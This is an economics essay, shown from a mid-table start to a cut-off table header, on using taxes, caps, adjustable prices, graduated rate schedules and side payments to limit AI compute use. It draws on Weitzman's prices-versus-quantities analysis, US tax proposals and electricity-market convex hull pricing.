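| 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 |

A charge of up to 3 only takes money from the owners. If they raised the price above 4, users would want fewer than 12 units and some chips would stand idle, so the owners accept a lower rent as long as it covers their running costs. Once the charge reaches 3, the rent only just covers those costs, so users pay any further increase and total compute use begins to fall.

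The duality theorem still applies if the planner counts the owners' running costs as well as the developers' values. Just below 12 units, another unit adds 4 − 1 = 3 to total value. Beyond 12, there are no more units to use, so a looser limit adds nothing. The curve of total value therefore has a kink at 12, and any price between 0 and 3 keeps the load at 12.

The table also shows why a tax set to maximize revenue would limit compute poorly. Revenue peaks at a charge of 3.5, when the load is still 10.5. A government that wanted to halve the load to 6 would have to charge 5 and accept less revenue.

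Owners of installed chips can absorb a charge even when there is no shortage, because they can't recover the purchase price by switching the chips off. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run. Its owner would keep it running until the charge reached $1.60, even if the user's price didn't rise. If the elasticity of demand is 1, halving use requires the user's price to rise to $4 while the amount the owner receives falls to 40 cents. The charge must then be $3.60, compared with $2 if the owner still received $2. With an elasticity of 2, it must be $2.43 instead of 83 cents.

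Over a longer period, the supply of chips isn't fixed. Suppose each unit of new capacity in the three-developer example costs 2 per year to build, on top of the running cost of 1. Without a charge, owners earn more than enough to justify building, so they expand until the price falls to 3 and the load reaches 15. With a charge of 2, they keep only 1 per unit after running costs, which is less than the cost of building, so they stop. The load stays at 12 at first because the existing chips still cover their running costs. As those chips wear out, the load falls to 9, where users pay 5 and new capacity just breaks even. A regulator that looked only at the first year would think the charge had failed, although it would eventually reduce the load to 40 percent below what it would be without one.

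For the same reason, ending tax breaks for new data centres affects compute only by changing how much companies build. Wyden's draft and a separate bill by Senator Mark Warner would both stop companies from deducting the full cost of certain data centre equipment in the year they buy it. This would not give companies a reason to run chips less once they are installed.

The effect of a charge also depends on which input is scarce. If chip factories are the bottleneck, part of the scarcity rent goes to chip makers. A charge on using chips lowers what buyers will pay for them, so chip makers may have to cut their prices before they have reason to make fewer chips. If electricity is the bottleneck, the rent goes to whoever has a grid connection. A data centre that can't get more power can still install more efficient chips, so it could keep running more operations without using more electricity.

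AI developers seem to have faced such shortages, since Anthropic has said that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. During a shortage, a small charge on all users might mostly reduce the profits of cloud companies and chip makers.

### Contracts for years ahead

Long-term contracts change how developers respond to a charge and who bears it. If compute rents for 4 per unit, the developer whose marginal value is 10 − x uses 6 units. If it pays for compute as it goes, adding a charge of 3 per unit cuts its use to 3 units. But if it has already agreed to pay rent on 6 units whether or not it uses them, only the charge affects its decision. The sixth unit is worth 4 to it, so it keeps using all 6 until the charge exceeds 4. A charge of 5 reduces its use to 5 units, compared with 1 unit if it had no contract.

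The developer in this example also bears the whole charge, because its rent is already fixed. If the law instead taxes the data centre operator, as Wyden's proposal generally would, the operator bears the tax unless the contract lets it pass new taxes on to the developer. Once the contract ends, the two sides negotiate a new rent that takes the tax into account, so which of them receives the bill matters much less.

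Anthropic's spending commitments could delay its response to a charge for years. Forlini reports that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion, which would cover about 14 years at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. If spending kept quadrupling every year, as You finds it has been, the money would last only a little over two years. Some of it may not be a firm obligation, because a plan to spend "up to" an amount may leave room to cut back. The more of it Anthropic has to pay regardless, the larger the charge needed to change how much compute it uses in the meantime.

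Electricity contracts can have the same effect. Faivre and Cen describe a rule in Ohio that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects other customers from paying for power lines that go unused. But once a data centre's use falls below 85 percent, further cuts save it less on its power bill, so a charge on compute has to provide more of the incentive to cut.

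A developer that can sublet its contracted chips responds to the charge much as if it had no contract, because it gives up rent from another company whenever it uses a chip. But subletting only moves compute to another user, so the total doesn't fall unless demand falls across the market.

Commitments could also make the response more sudden. A developer that owes fixed payments might run out of money if it also had to pay a large charge, and its creditors could put all its compute on the market at once. Total use would then depend on whether other companies wanted the chips at the new price.

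### Moving abroad and avoiding the meter

A charge in one country can reduce compute use there without reducing the world total much. Suppose compute costs $2 an hour at home and $2.50 abroad, where there is no charge. If a developer can move all its work, it will never pay more than $2.50. With an elasticity of 1, its total use falls by at most 20 percent, however high the charge. At any charge above 50 cents an hour, its use at home falls to zero, so a regulator that counted only domestic use would greatly overestimate the effect.

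Developers can move many AI workloads abroad, especially experiments and data generation. But moving takes time if foreign data centres are already full, and the cost of compute abroad would rise as more developers arrived. The 50-cent limit is therefore likely to be looser in the first few years, before companies have had time to build data centres abroad.

Lautz and colleagues object that Wyden's and Warner's plans apply only to investment in the United States, so both may push data centres overseas. Lincicome makes the same point about blocking data centres. This is a reason not to act for someone who wants the jobs and tax revenue to stay in America, but a regulator with a global target could instead conclude that more countries need to take part.

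Wyden's staff leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. They suggest considering America's lead in advanced data centres and the non-tax barriers that might keep companies from leaving. But they say the tax would apply to services that data centres in space provide to American customers. Sanders's bill contains rules to stop companies from moving offshore to avoid its tax on stock, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

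Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where the customer is, so a developer that moved its servers abroad would still owe tax on its sales to people in Greece or Argentina. This works for compute that serves customers, but a training run has no customers and so no place of sale. To cover training, a government would have to charge for the chips wherever they were, or tax imported AI services according to the compute that went into them. The second option would require foreign developers to disclose how much compute they used.

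A coalition could cover more of the world's compute, but much would depend on who joined. A group with many customers would be enough for a token tax, while a charge on chip-hours would need the countries where the chips are. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States and China have most of the AI supply chain and could use their power to block token taxes elsewhere, much as the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. They suggest that a group of willing countries could resist such pressure better than one country alone.

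Developers can also avoid a charge on tokens without relocating. A company can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on its own computers without buying tokens. Casar's bill would tax companies that deploy such models to reduce their workforce costs, so the tax authority would have to establish why a company was using the model. With a charge on chip-hours, the reason wouldn't matter, but the authority would still have to find the chips. Irwin and colleagues point to an earlier proposal by Sastry and colleagues for an international registry of advanced chips.

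A higher charge gives companies more reason to cheat. At Salinas's rate, a company would owe about $120 a year for an H100 that ran constantly. At $2 an hour, it would owe $17,520, so hiding 1,000 chips would save it $17.5 million a year. A metering system that worked for a small tax might therefore fail under a charge large enough to halve total compute.

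## Can the right price be found without knowing developers' demand?

A regulator has to choose a price without seeing developers' value curves. Suppose it expects the three developers in the earlier example to want 24 − 3λ units in total, but actual demand is equally likely to be 6 units higher or 6 units lower at every price. To meet a target of 12, the regulator would charge 4, and the load would be 18 or 6. With 12 tradable allowances, the load would stay at 12, but an allowance would trade at 6 or 2.

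Guessing the wrong price matters less if the regulator can change it later, so the hardest case is a price that must stay fixed.

### A price set once

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares the two policies for a planner that is unsure what it costs to produce something, such as clean air. To apply the argument to compute, suppose that each unit does some harm to other people, and that the regulator wants to maximize the value of compute minus this harm. *Marginal harm*, the harm from a little more compute, is 4 per unit at a load of 12 and rises by m with each further unit. Developers' expected marginal value at 12 units is also 4, so 12 is the best target.

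If demand is 6 units higher than expected, compute is worth 2 more per unit at any load. At a price of 4, developers use 6 units more than a cap of 12 would allow. Those units are worth an average of 5 each, or 30 in total, and add 24 + 18m of harm, so the price does better than the cap by 6 − 18m. If demand is 6 units lower than expected, developers use 6 units fewer than they would under the cap. Those units would have been worth an average of 3 each, so developers lose 18 in value, while harm falls by 24 − 18m. The price again does better by 6 − 18m.

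The same steps give a general formula. Let c be the amount by which marginal value falls with each unit, here 1/3, and let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about marginal value, here 4. An error of e changes the load by e/c, and the average advantage of the price over the cap is

σ²/(2c) − mσ²/(2c²).

The first term is the benefit of letting developers use more compute when it is worth more. The second is the extra harm from an unpredictable load, because 6 extra units add more harm than 6 fewer units remove. The price is better than the cap if m is less than c, and worse if m is greater. With m = 1, the cap would be better by 12.

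Because σ² multiplies both terms, greater uncertainty widens the difference between the two policies without changing which is better. The slope c matters more. When c is large, developers use nearly the same amount at any price, so the two policies hardly differ. When c is small, a slight pricing error changes the load a lot, and the c² in the second term makes the cap much safer. Weitzman concludes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

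Uncertainty about how strongly developers respond to price also favours the cap. Suppose a price change could have either half or one and a half times its expected effect on the load. The second term then grows by a quarter, according to a formula in one of Weitzman's footnotes, so the price is better only if m is below about 0.27. The range of elasticities that seem plausible for AI compute is wider than the range assumed here.

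Uncertainty about the level of harm doesn't appear in the formula, because on average it affects both policies equally. It does affect the comparison if compute tends to be unusually valuable and unusually harmful at the same time. A breakthrough that let AI systems do much more research on their own might well make it both. If marginal harm rose or fell by 1 whenever marginal value rose or fell by 2, the price's advantage would shrink from 6 − 18m to −18m. The cap would then be better whenever marginal harm rises with the load at all.

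Weitzman also finds that prices do relatively better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently. With five similar developers, the regulator's errors about each one would partly cancel out in the total, and the second term would be a fifth as large. But Weitzman compares prices with a fixed quota for each producer, and tradable allowances would avoid much of the waste such quotas cause. AI developers also use similar technology and compete for the same customers, so the regulator would probably err in the same direction for all of them.

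### Thresholds and gradual harm

Caps look best when harm rises sharply once use passes a known level. Suppose a power grid fails if developers use more than 15 units. To prevent this when demand is high, the price must be at least 5, but at that price developers will use only 3 units if demand is low. A cap of 15 protects the grid and lets them use 15 units in either case. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering a price per flight could bring in too few or too many.

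Applying this reasoning to AI, felipecalerof recommends caps for catastrophic risks, which could arise suddenly, and taxes for unemployment and other social harms, which will probably grow more smoothly.

The case for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a disaster would cost 80, and the load that triggers it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 units. Each extra unit in that range then adds 80/20 = 4 to expected harm. Marginal harm is constant, so m is zero and a price of 4 does better than a cap of 12. A catastrophic risk can therefore favour a price, although the possibility that compute becomes more valuable and more dangerous together still counts against using one.

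Harm can also depend on a total that builds up over many years, as it does with greenhouse gases. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that the relative slopes still matter in such cases, and that for climate change a price brings several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. One year's emissions add little to the stock, so the harm from another tonne barely changes during the year. The same would be true of AI if the danger depended on all the research compute that developers had ever used, but not if it came from overloading the power grid, which can happen in an afternoon.

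*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) shows that the original rule can still apply to a country acting without a coalition. When several jurisdictions set policies strategically and their uncertainties are independent, each should compare its own two slopes. Independence is again doubtful for AI, since the same companies and breakthroughs would affect every country.

### Correcting the price

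The comparison loses its force if the regulator can revise its policy as soon as it learns something new. A simple way to revise a price is to raise it when the load exceeds the target and lower it when the load falls short:

new price = old price + s × (load − target),

where s is the step size and the price never goes below zero. If demand is 24 − 3λ, the target is 12 and s is 0.2, the price approaches 4 within a few rounds.

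| Round | Price | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 3.74 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 12.3 |

The regulator only needs to know the load and the target. The rule works because the slope of the bound μ(λ) is the target minus the load, so each change moves the price towards the point where the bound is lowest. If costs are convex, that point is an enforcing price.

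With a step of s, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 3s. A step of 1/3 would reach the right price in one round, and steps between 1/3 and 2/3 overshoot but still settle. At exactly 2/3, the price alternates between 0, where the load is 24, and 8, where the load is 0. Above 2/3, the rule diverges because near the right price each error is larger than the one before.

The limit on the step is 2 divided by how much the load falls per unit of price, which the regulator doesn't know. For the two developers whose marginal values fell only from 5.1 to 4.9, the limit would be 0.02, so a step of 0.2 would be ten times too large. In the example of two racing developers, moderate rivalry doubled the effect of a price change on the load, which would halve the limit. In a footnote on planning by small adjustments, Weitzman notes that convergence takes forever if the step is too small and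 doesn't happen if it is too large.

Delays make large steps even riskier. If contracts keep developers from responding to a new price until one round later, the limit on the step size falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A step of 1/3 would have been perfect without the delay, but with it the price cycles through 4, 8, 8, 4, 0, 0. The regulator keeps raising the price because it hasn't yet seen the effect of the last increase.

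### Lumpy demand makes the price cycle

In the earlier example, developers A and B each need 10 units for training runs worth 60 and 40, so no price can enforce a target of 15. If the regulator starts at a price of 3.7 and uses a step of 0.1, both developers go ahead. The load is then 20, so the regulator raises the price to 4.2 and B drops out. That cuts the load to 10, so the regulator lowers the price back to 3.7 and B returns.

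A smaller step doesn't help much. With a step of 0.01, the price would eventually move back and forth by only 0.05, but the load would still swing between 10 and 20.

The average load is 15, exactly on target. That is useful if the target is cumulative, such as 30 units over two years, and B can stop and restart its run without losing much. It doesn't help a grid that can carry only 15 units at a time. B is also unlikely to keep stopping and restarting if it understands the pattern. The price averages 3.95, so B would make a small profit by running all the time, and the price would have to rise further before B stopped.

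Lumpy demand doesn't cause a lasting cycle if the target is enforceable and the step is small enough. With a target of 10 and a step of 0.1, the price would rise from 3.7 to 4.7 and stay there, because A alone uses 10 units. With a step of 0.3, the price would rise to 6.7, which is also above A's critical price. The load would fall to zero, the price would drop back to 3.7, and the load would keep alternating between 20 and 0, even though any price between 4 and 6 would hit the target.

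Data networks have the same difficulty. Lee, Mazumdar and Shroff's *Non-convexity Issues for Internet Rate Control with Multi-class Services* shows that methods designed for concave value curves can make a network unstable and congested when some users have concave curves and others have S-shaped ones, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. In the paper's remedy, users stop sending data after repeatedly finding that they have nothing to gain at the current price. If B withdrew in this way, the cycle would end with a steady load of 10, 5 units below the target. The shortfall matters less in a network with many small users.

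### How many trials does it take?

Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, study how quickly an authority can find the right prices by watching how people respond. Their example is a road authority that wants a certain pattern of traffic but doesn't know how congestion slows each road. It posts tolls, observes the traffic, and tries again. They prove that it can find suitable tolls, if any exist, in a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The tolls produce the pattern exactly if each road's delay rises in a straight line with traffic, and as closely as the authority likes if the delays follow more general polynomials.

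The authority doesn't have to work out the delay formulas, and doing so may be impossible. If every driver must take the same road, for example, the traffic is the same whatever the delay, so observing it can't identify the formula. The proof uses the ellipsoid method to search over tolls and delay formulas together. Whenever a set of tolls fails, the resulting traffic rules out some combinations of tolls and formulas, and the search continues among the rest.

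A similar result covers players large enough to notice their own effect on congestion, as long as there is always only one equilibrium. That makes it more relevant to AI developers. But Bhaskar and colleagues assume a fixed amount of traffic, so the results fit developers' decisions about where to run their work better than decisions about how much to run. They also prove that the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the number of roads, even in very simple networks. If the same holds for compute, a regulator with separate hourly targets at 10 sites would have 240 prices to find and might need hundreds of trials.

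Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, study a seller who wants a buyer to choose a particular bundle of goods. Their method raises the price of each good that the buyer takes too much of and lowers the price of each good that the buyer takes too little of, in proportion to the gap. This is the regulator's adjustment rule, except that the seller finally charges the average of all the prices it has tried. In their general version, the number of observations needed is at most proportional to

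dK²γ²/(ε⁴σ²).

Here d is the number of goods, K is an upper bound on how much the buyer can value an extra unit, γ is the size of the range of possible purchases, and ε is the error the seller will accept. σ measures how sharply the buyer's value curve bends, and corresponds to c in the earlier example. Halving ε multiplies the limit by 16.

The guarantee applies to the three developers' total demand, because price-taking developers with concave value curves together respond to a price as one large buyer would. But it is very loose for a single resource. With the example's numbers and an acceptable error of 1 unit, the detailed version of the formula gives more than 10 million rounds, while the process in the table above gets that close in four. The formula covers the worst case and uses a cautious step size, whereas the example's step of 0.2 happened to suit the demand curve.

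Roth and colleagues show that far fewer observations are enough if the buyer always makes exactly the best choice. With one resource, a regulator could keep halving the range of possible prices. Starting from 0 to 10, it would try 5, 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and 4.06, and the last gives a load of 11.8. But halving relies on every observation being right. If demand shifts during the search, the regulator may already have discarded the range that contains the new price, whereas the slower adjustment rule can recover.

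It can also tolerate small mistakes by the buyer. If the three developers' choices left them 0.5 short of their best total payoff, a loss of about 2 percent, the theorem would apply only if the acceptable error were set above about 3.5 units. The value curve must also bend everywhere, which rules out developers like A and B.

Both papers assume that people respond to current prices and ignore how their response will affect later ones. *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (2020) makes the same assumption and explains that it is natural when people benefit from having their preferences learned, as viewers do when a streaming service recommends films. AI developers would instead have an incentive to hide their preferences, because the regulator would use what it learned to charge them.

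### Developers that try to move the price

Suppose the load is on target at a price of 4 and the regulator uses a step of 0.2. The first developer normally uses 6 units, which leaves it with 18 after the charge. If it uses only 5 this year, it has 17.5. The load is then 11, so next year's price falls to 3.8 and the developer has 19.2, which is a gain of 1.2 in return for the 0.5 it gave up this year.

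Smaller steps would reduce next year's gain, but the price would also take longer to recover. For any step size at which the rule converges, cutting 1 unit for one year lowers later prices by a total of 1/3, so a patient developer that uses 6 units a year saves about 2 in total. Smaller steps would therefore deter only a developer that cares mainly about the next year or two from making the cut.

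In a race, a developer may prefer to push the price up. Suppose the first developer uses 7 units instead of 6, which raises next year's price to 4.2. The extra unit costs it 0.5 this year, and the higher price costs it about 1.2 next year but also leads its two rivals to cut their combined use by 0.4 units. The developer gains overall if each unit its rivals use reduces its payoff by more than about 4.2.

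Weitzman observes that producers have an incentive to distort information while a planner is still deciding on a plan, but can't easily hide the truth once the plan is in force and the planner can measure their output. With an adjustable price, these two stages overlap, because the planner uses developers' actual usage each year to set the next year's price.

If developers keep holding back, the regulator may still hit its target, though at a lower price, because the adjustment rule stops changing the price only when the load is on target. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) measures how much efficiency such behavior loses in a related system. Each user offers a payment, and a manager divides a fixed capacity in proportion to the offers. The price per unit is the total of the offers divided by the capacity, so the manager doesn't need to know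 anyone's value curve.

A developer that anticipates its effect on the price bids as if its marginal value were lower by a percentage equal to its share of the capacity. For example, a developer with half the capacity would bid as if each extra unit were worth half as much to it. The table shows the result for the three developers sharing 12 units.

| | Price-taking | Anticipating their effect |
|---|---|---|
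| Price | 4 | 2.62 |
| Units used by each | 6, 4, 2 | 5.31, 4.05, 2.64 |
| Total value | 76 | 75.6 |
| Total payments | 48 | 31.4 |

The load is 12 in both cases. The developers lose less than 1 percent of the total value, but the regulator collects a third less revenue. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the loss of value cannot exceed 25 percent if value curves are concave and increasing. The loss approaches 25 percent when one large user values each unit at 1 and very many small users value each unit at 0.5. The large user limits its demand and takes only half of the capacity, although giving it all of the capacity would maximize total value.

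This guarantee is for a single round of bidding for a fixed total. If the price instead responds immediately to how much developers use, total use can change. Suppose the regulator sets the price at a third of total use, so that using 12 units means a price of 4. Developers that took the price as given would use 12 units, but developers that considered their own effect on the price would use only 10.3. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) studies prices of this kind that equal the cost of serving one more unit. If that cost rises in a straight line with total use, users lose at most a third of the value that would be left after costs. With other cost curves, the loss can be arbitrarily close to all of that value.

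For a regulator that cares mainly about the load, correcting the price after the fact is therefore fairly robust to this kind of manipulation, as long as costs are convex and developers behave similarly each year. A developer could still disrupt the correction by alternating between high and low use.

### Chasing a growing target

All these methods need demand to stay stable long enough to be measured. Growth figures for AI vary widely. The IEA's newer projection for data centres' electricity use implies growth of 16 percent a year, and compute should grow faster because chips are becoming more efficient. At the other extreme, Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling every year, partly because the company is catching up with competitors.

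If the elasticity of demand is ε and demand at a given price grows by a factor of G each year, the full price has to grow by a factor of G^(1/ε) each year to keep the load constant.

| Yearly growth in demand | Yearly price rise if ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 | If ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 35% | 16% | 8% |
| Doubling | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Quadrupling | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |

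With demand doubling every year and an elasticity of 1, the full price of an H100-hour would have to rise from $2 to $16 in three years. If suppliers kept their price at $2, the regulator's charge would be $14. If they cut their price by 30 percent a year, the regulator's charge would be $15.31. Cheaper hardware therefore adds little to the charge when demand is growing this fast.

Falling prices matter more when demand at a given price is stable. Suppose a regulator halves the load by adding a $2 charge to the $2 rent, and suppliers then cut the rent by 30 percent a year. After three years the full price is $2.69, and the load has risen by about half. If the regulator had instead set the charge at 100 percent of the rent, the load would have nearly tripled. To keep the full price at $4, the regulator would have to raise the charge to $3.31.

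The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this problem in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, when GPT-4 was still a leading model. A proposal had called for a small tax on each request to a language model. Mowshowitz objected that the price of compute was falling rapidly, so the tax would at best cause a short delay unless it made up most of the marginal cost of using a model.

A one-off tax only delays growth in the load, so the charge has to keep rising to hold the load down for longer. If the load is doubling every year and the elasticity is 1, a tax that raises the full price by 10 percent delays growth by 50 days. A 3 percent tax on data centres' receipts raises the full price by 3.1 percent and delays growth by 16 days. Doubling the price delays it by a year, or by six months if the load is quadrupling every year.

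According to felipecalerof, the erosion of a fixed tax also has an advantage. A long slowdown builds up pressure as chips and algorithms improve, and a tax releases some of it by letting developers use more compute as they become willing to pay more. This is a reason to let total compute use grow gradually, but it doesn't help a regulator that wants to keep it constant.

An adjustment rule can track growth in demand, but it always lags behind. Suppose that in each round the regulator multiplies the full price by the square root of the load divided by the target, so the price doubles if the load is four times the target. This rule converges for any constant elasticity below 4 if demand is stable and developers respond within a round. But if demand doubles every year and the elasticity is 1, the load settles above the target by an amount that depends on how often the regulator adjusts the price.

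| How often the price changes | Load, relative to the target |
|---|---|
| Every year | 4 times |
| Every quarter | 1.41 times |
| Every month | 1.12 times |

If the price changes once a year, the load has to reach four times the target before the rule doubles the price, which is just enough to offset a year's growth. The regulator can avoid this by adding expected growth to the rule, so that the price doubles every year even when the load is on target. felipecalerof suggests something similar, a price path set in advance from forecasts of AI progress, which officials could override. The load would then exceed the target only to the extent that demand grew faster than expected. If demand quadrupled every year instead of doubling, yearly price changes would again leave the load at four times the target.

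Changing the price monthly would keep the load much closer to the target, but only if developers could respond within a month. Long chip contracts make that unlikely for large cuts in compute use. If the rule changes the price faster than developers can respond, it can cause the same swings as a step that is too large.

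## Can a graduated schedule, side payments or tradable permits do better?

A uniform price cannot reach some targets, however well the regulator knows developers' demand. For example, the developer that can use 0, 4 or 10 units will not choose 4 at any uniform price. It could easily use 4 if told to, and other instruments can get it to do so. But they all require more of the regulator than a uniform price does, such as better information, closer policing or a willingness to pay companies individually.

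### Rates that rise with usage

In that example, the small model uses 4 units and is worth 12, and the large one uses 10 units and is worth 50. Suppose the regulator charges 2 per unit for the first 4 units and 7 for each unit beyond that. The small model costs 8 in charges, leaving the developer a profit of 4. The large one costs 8 + 42 = 50, leaving no profit, so the developer trains the small one. Two such developers together use 8 units and meet a target of 8, whereas a uniform price could only produce a total of 0, 10 or 20.

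The schedule works because the first rate is below 3 and the second is above 6.33, two conditions that no single price can meet.

When developers differ, a graduated schedule can also reach a total load that no uniform price can. Take developers A, B and C, whose training runs use 10, 10 and 5 units and are worth 60, 40 and 10. No uniform price gives a load of 15. But suppose each developer's first 5 units cost 1 each and further units cost 9 each. C's run then costs 5 and A's costs 50, so both go ahead. B's run would also cost 50, more than it is worth, so B stays out and the load is 15.

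This works much more generally.

**If the planner's best allocation uses exactly u, some common price schedule makes it a best choice for every developer.**

To see why, suppose the regulator sells the planner's amounts as packages, one for each developer, and sets prohibitive prices for all other amounts. Each developer wants at most one package, so the packages are gross substitutes, and Kelso and Crawford's theorem guarantees prices that clear the market. Swapping packages between developers wouldn't change the load, so the planner would already have made any swap that raised total value. The planner's allocation therefore maximizes the total value of the packages, and at the market-clearing prices each developer is willing to buy the package the planner chose for it.

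Even this cannot produce a load of 15 from A and B alone. The schedule also has to fit the value curves closely. If B's run turned out to be worth 55 instead of 40, B would also go ahead, and the load would be 25.

### The loophole

The argument assumes that a developer buys only one package. Suppose the developer with the large model sets up three affiliates, which use 4, 4 and 2 units. They pay 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 instead of 50, so the large model now leaves the group with 30. If both developers do this, the load is 20 instead of 8.

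With rising rates, a company can always save by splitting into affiliates once its use passes the first threshold. With enough affiliates, it pays the lowest rate on every unit, and the schedule becomes a uniform price of 2. With falling rates, small developers would pool their purchases to get the discount. To reward neither splitting nor pooling, a schedule must charge the same for x + y units as it charges for x and y separately, and only a uniform price does this.

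The regulator therefore has to count affiliates together. Companies could evade a cap on each company's compute in the same way, as felipecalerof notes. Counting only companies under common ownership may not be enough, because a developer could also pay an independent company to run experiments for it. felipecalerof would count as a company's research compute any computing or paid use of models that the company controls and that benefits its research and development.

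If rates rise with a company's use, the combined bill for Microsoft and OpenAI can depend heavily on which of them the regulator attributes compute to, so companies would have reason to dispute each case. Under a uniform price, the combined bill is the same either way.

### From schedule to quota

A schedule with only two rates can suit some developers and be badly wrong for others. Suppose a developer ten times the size of the first can use 40 units of compute for a model worth 120, or 100 units for one worth 500. Its compute is worth as much per unit as the first developer's. But under rates of 2 and 7, the smaller model costs 260 and the larger one 680. Both cost more than they are worth, so the developer shuts down. The regulator could set a higher threshold for larger companies, but would then have to decide how large each company ought to be.

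The threshold causes a subtler loss among the three developers with curved values. At 4 units, their marginal values are 6, 4 and 2, and none of them gains by using more or less than the threshold, so all three use exactly 4 units. The total value is 72, the same as with equal quotas, while a uniform price would give 76 at the same load.

A higher second rate makes the schedule even more like a quota. If the large model is worth 60 instead of 50, a rate of 7 no longer stops the first developer from training it, but a rate of 10 does. At a rate of 100, almost no unexpected rise in demand would push a developer past the threshold. The regulator gains certainty about the load, but loses the main advantage of a price, which is that developers with more valuable uses can go ahead.

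### Paying developers to hold back

The regulator could instead keep a uniform price and compensate developers that lose by following its plan. At a price of 5, training the small model leaves the developer 8 worse off than using no compute or training the large model. A payment of 8 for training the small model would make the three options equally good, and a slightly larger one would make the small model the best choice. The regulator would collect 20 from the developer and pay back 8.

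That 8 is also the duality gap. In general, a developer's *side payment* is its best payoff at the posted price minus its payoff from the amount the regulator assigns to it. The best payoffs add up to μ(λ) − λu. If the assigned amounts add up to u, their payoffs add up to total value minus λu, so the side payments add up to μ(λ) minus total value. For this developer, the side payment would be 20 at a price of 3, 8 at 5 and 16 at 7. The lowest possible total is the duality gap, and the regulator reaches it by charging the price at which μ(λ) is lowest.

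Electricity economists call this method *convex hull pricing* and the side payments *uplift*. Gribik, Hogan and Pope developed it in *Market-Clearing Electricity Prices and Energy Uplift* (2007) for markets where no price alone would lead the owners of power stations to follow the cheapest plan for running them. *Modified convex hull pricing for power markets with price-sensitive load* (2017) confirms that the total compensation equals the duality gap. According to *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing* (2016), the grid operator in the American Midwest uses an approximation of the method.

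Schiro, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Convex Hull Pricing in Electricity Markets*, give an example with two power stations. One supplies its first 40 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour and another 15 at $60. The other supplies either 25 megawatts or nothing, at an average cost of $36 per megawatt-hour. At a demand of 45 megawatts, an extra megawatt-hour costs $60, because it comes from the first station's $60 output. At 55 megawatts, the operator has switched on the second station and turned the first one down, so an extra megawatt-hour costs only $20. The convex hull price is $36 at both levels. It never falls when demand rises, which makes it a steadier signal than the cost of an extra megawatt-hour.

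Schiro and colleagues also point out that the side payment doesn't depend on what the recipient does, so the operator has to withhold it from stations that don't follow instructions. Likewise, if the developer received 8 regardless of its compute usage, it could take the money and train the large model anyway.

Part of the duality gap may not correspond to any payment to a developer. With a target of 15 and only A and B in the market, the planner lets A run alone, and at a price of 4 neither developer needs compensation. The gap of 20 comes from the 5 unused units at 4 each. Schiro and colleagues call the corresponding cost in electricity markets an "excess product payment", which arises when the operator has bought more of something than it needs at a positive price. In the compute example, the regulator collects 20 less than it would if developers used the whole target, and side payments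 can't raise total use to 15.

### A separate price for the lumpy decision

O'Neill, Sotkiewicz and colleagues (2001), in *Equilibrium Prices in Markets With Nonconvexities*, give each yes-or-no decision its own price, as if it were a product. They first find the best plan in whole numbers, then fix every yes-or-no decision at its value in that plan, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The dual of this program gives one price for the actual product and another for each decision.

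One of their examples, from the economist Herbert Scarf, involves two types of factory. A "Smokestack" factory costs 53 to build, makes up to 16 units and spends 3 on each. A "High Tech" factory costs 30, makes up to 7 units and spends 2 on each. The cheapest way to make 61 units is with three Smokestack factories and two High Tech ones. No single price per unit would lead companies to follow this plan. O'Neill and colleagues pay 3 per unit, plus 53 for building a Smokestack factory and 23 for building a High Tech one. Every factory then exactly covers its costs. Paying the full 30 for a High Tech factory would make it profitable, and companies would build more of them than the plan needs.

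The same method applies to the earlier data centre, which costs 30 to open and can run up to 10 units of compute worth 8 each. Suppose the regulator wants the developer to open it but use only 4 units. The regulator can charge 8 per unit and pay the developer 30 for opening it, so it collects 32 and keeps 2. With convex hull pricing, it would charge 5 per unit and pay 18, and would again keep 2. But at a price of 8, the developer doesn't care how many units it uses once the data centre is open. O'Neill and colleagues solve this problem by writing the quantity into the contract, but a regulator that can do that doesn't need the price to control the developer's usage.

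### What side payments cost

Side payments go to particular companies, which makes them hard to defend in public. They also reward developers for misstating their plans. If the developer claims that its small model is worth 8 instead of 12, its side payment at a price of 5 rises from 8 to 12, and it keeps the extra 4. If other developers hold the price down to 4, the large model would leave it with a profit of 10, which the regulator has to compensate it for giving up. It could then also gain by exaggerating what the large model is worth. *Does Financial Trading Smooth Non-Convex Markets?* (Stevens, Cramton and Toniotti, 2026) lists similar complaints that side payments in electricity markets discriminate between companies, hide costs from the public price and can encourage gaming.

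No pricing rule keeps every kind of side payment low. *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* (Ahunbay, Bichler and Knörr, 2022) compares rules on a standard test network with 32 generators and 17 consumers over one winter day. It measures how much participants could gain by switching to their best alternative, how much they could gain by adjusting only their quantities without switching a power station on or off, and how much it would take to cover participants' losses.

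| Pricing rule | Gain from best alternative | Losses to cover | Gain from adjusting quantities |
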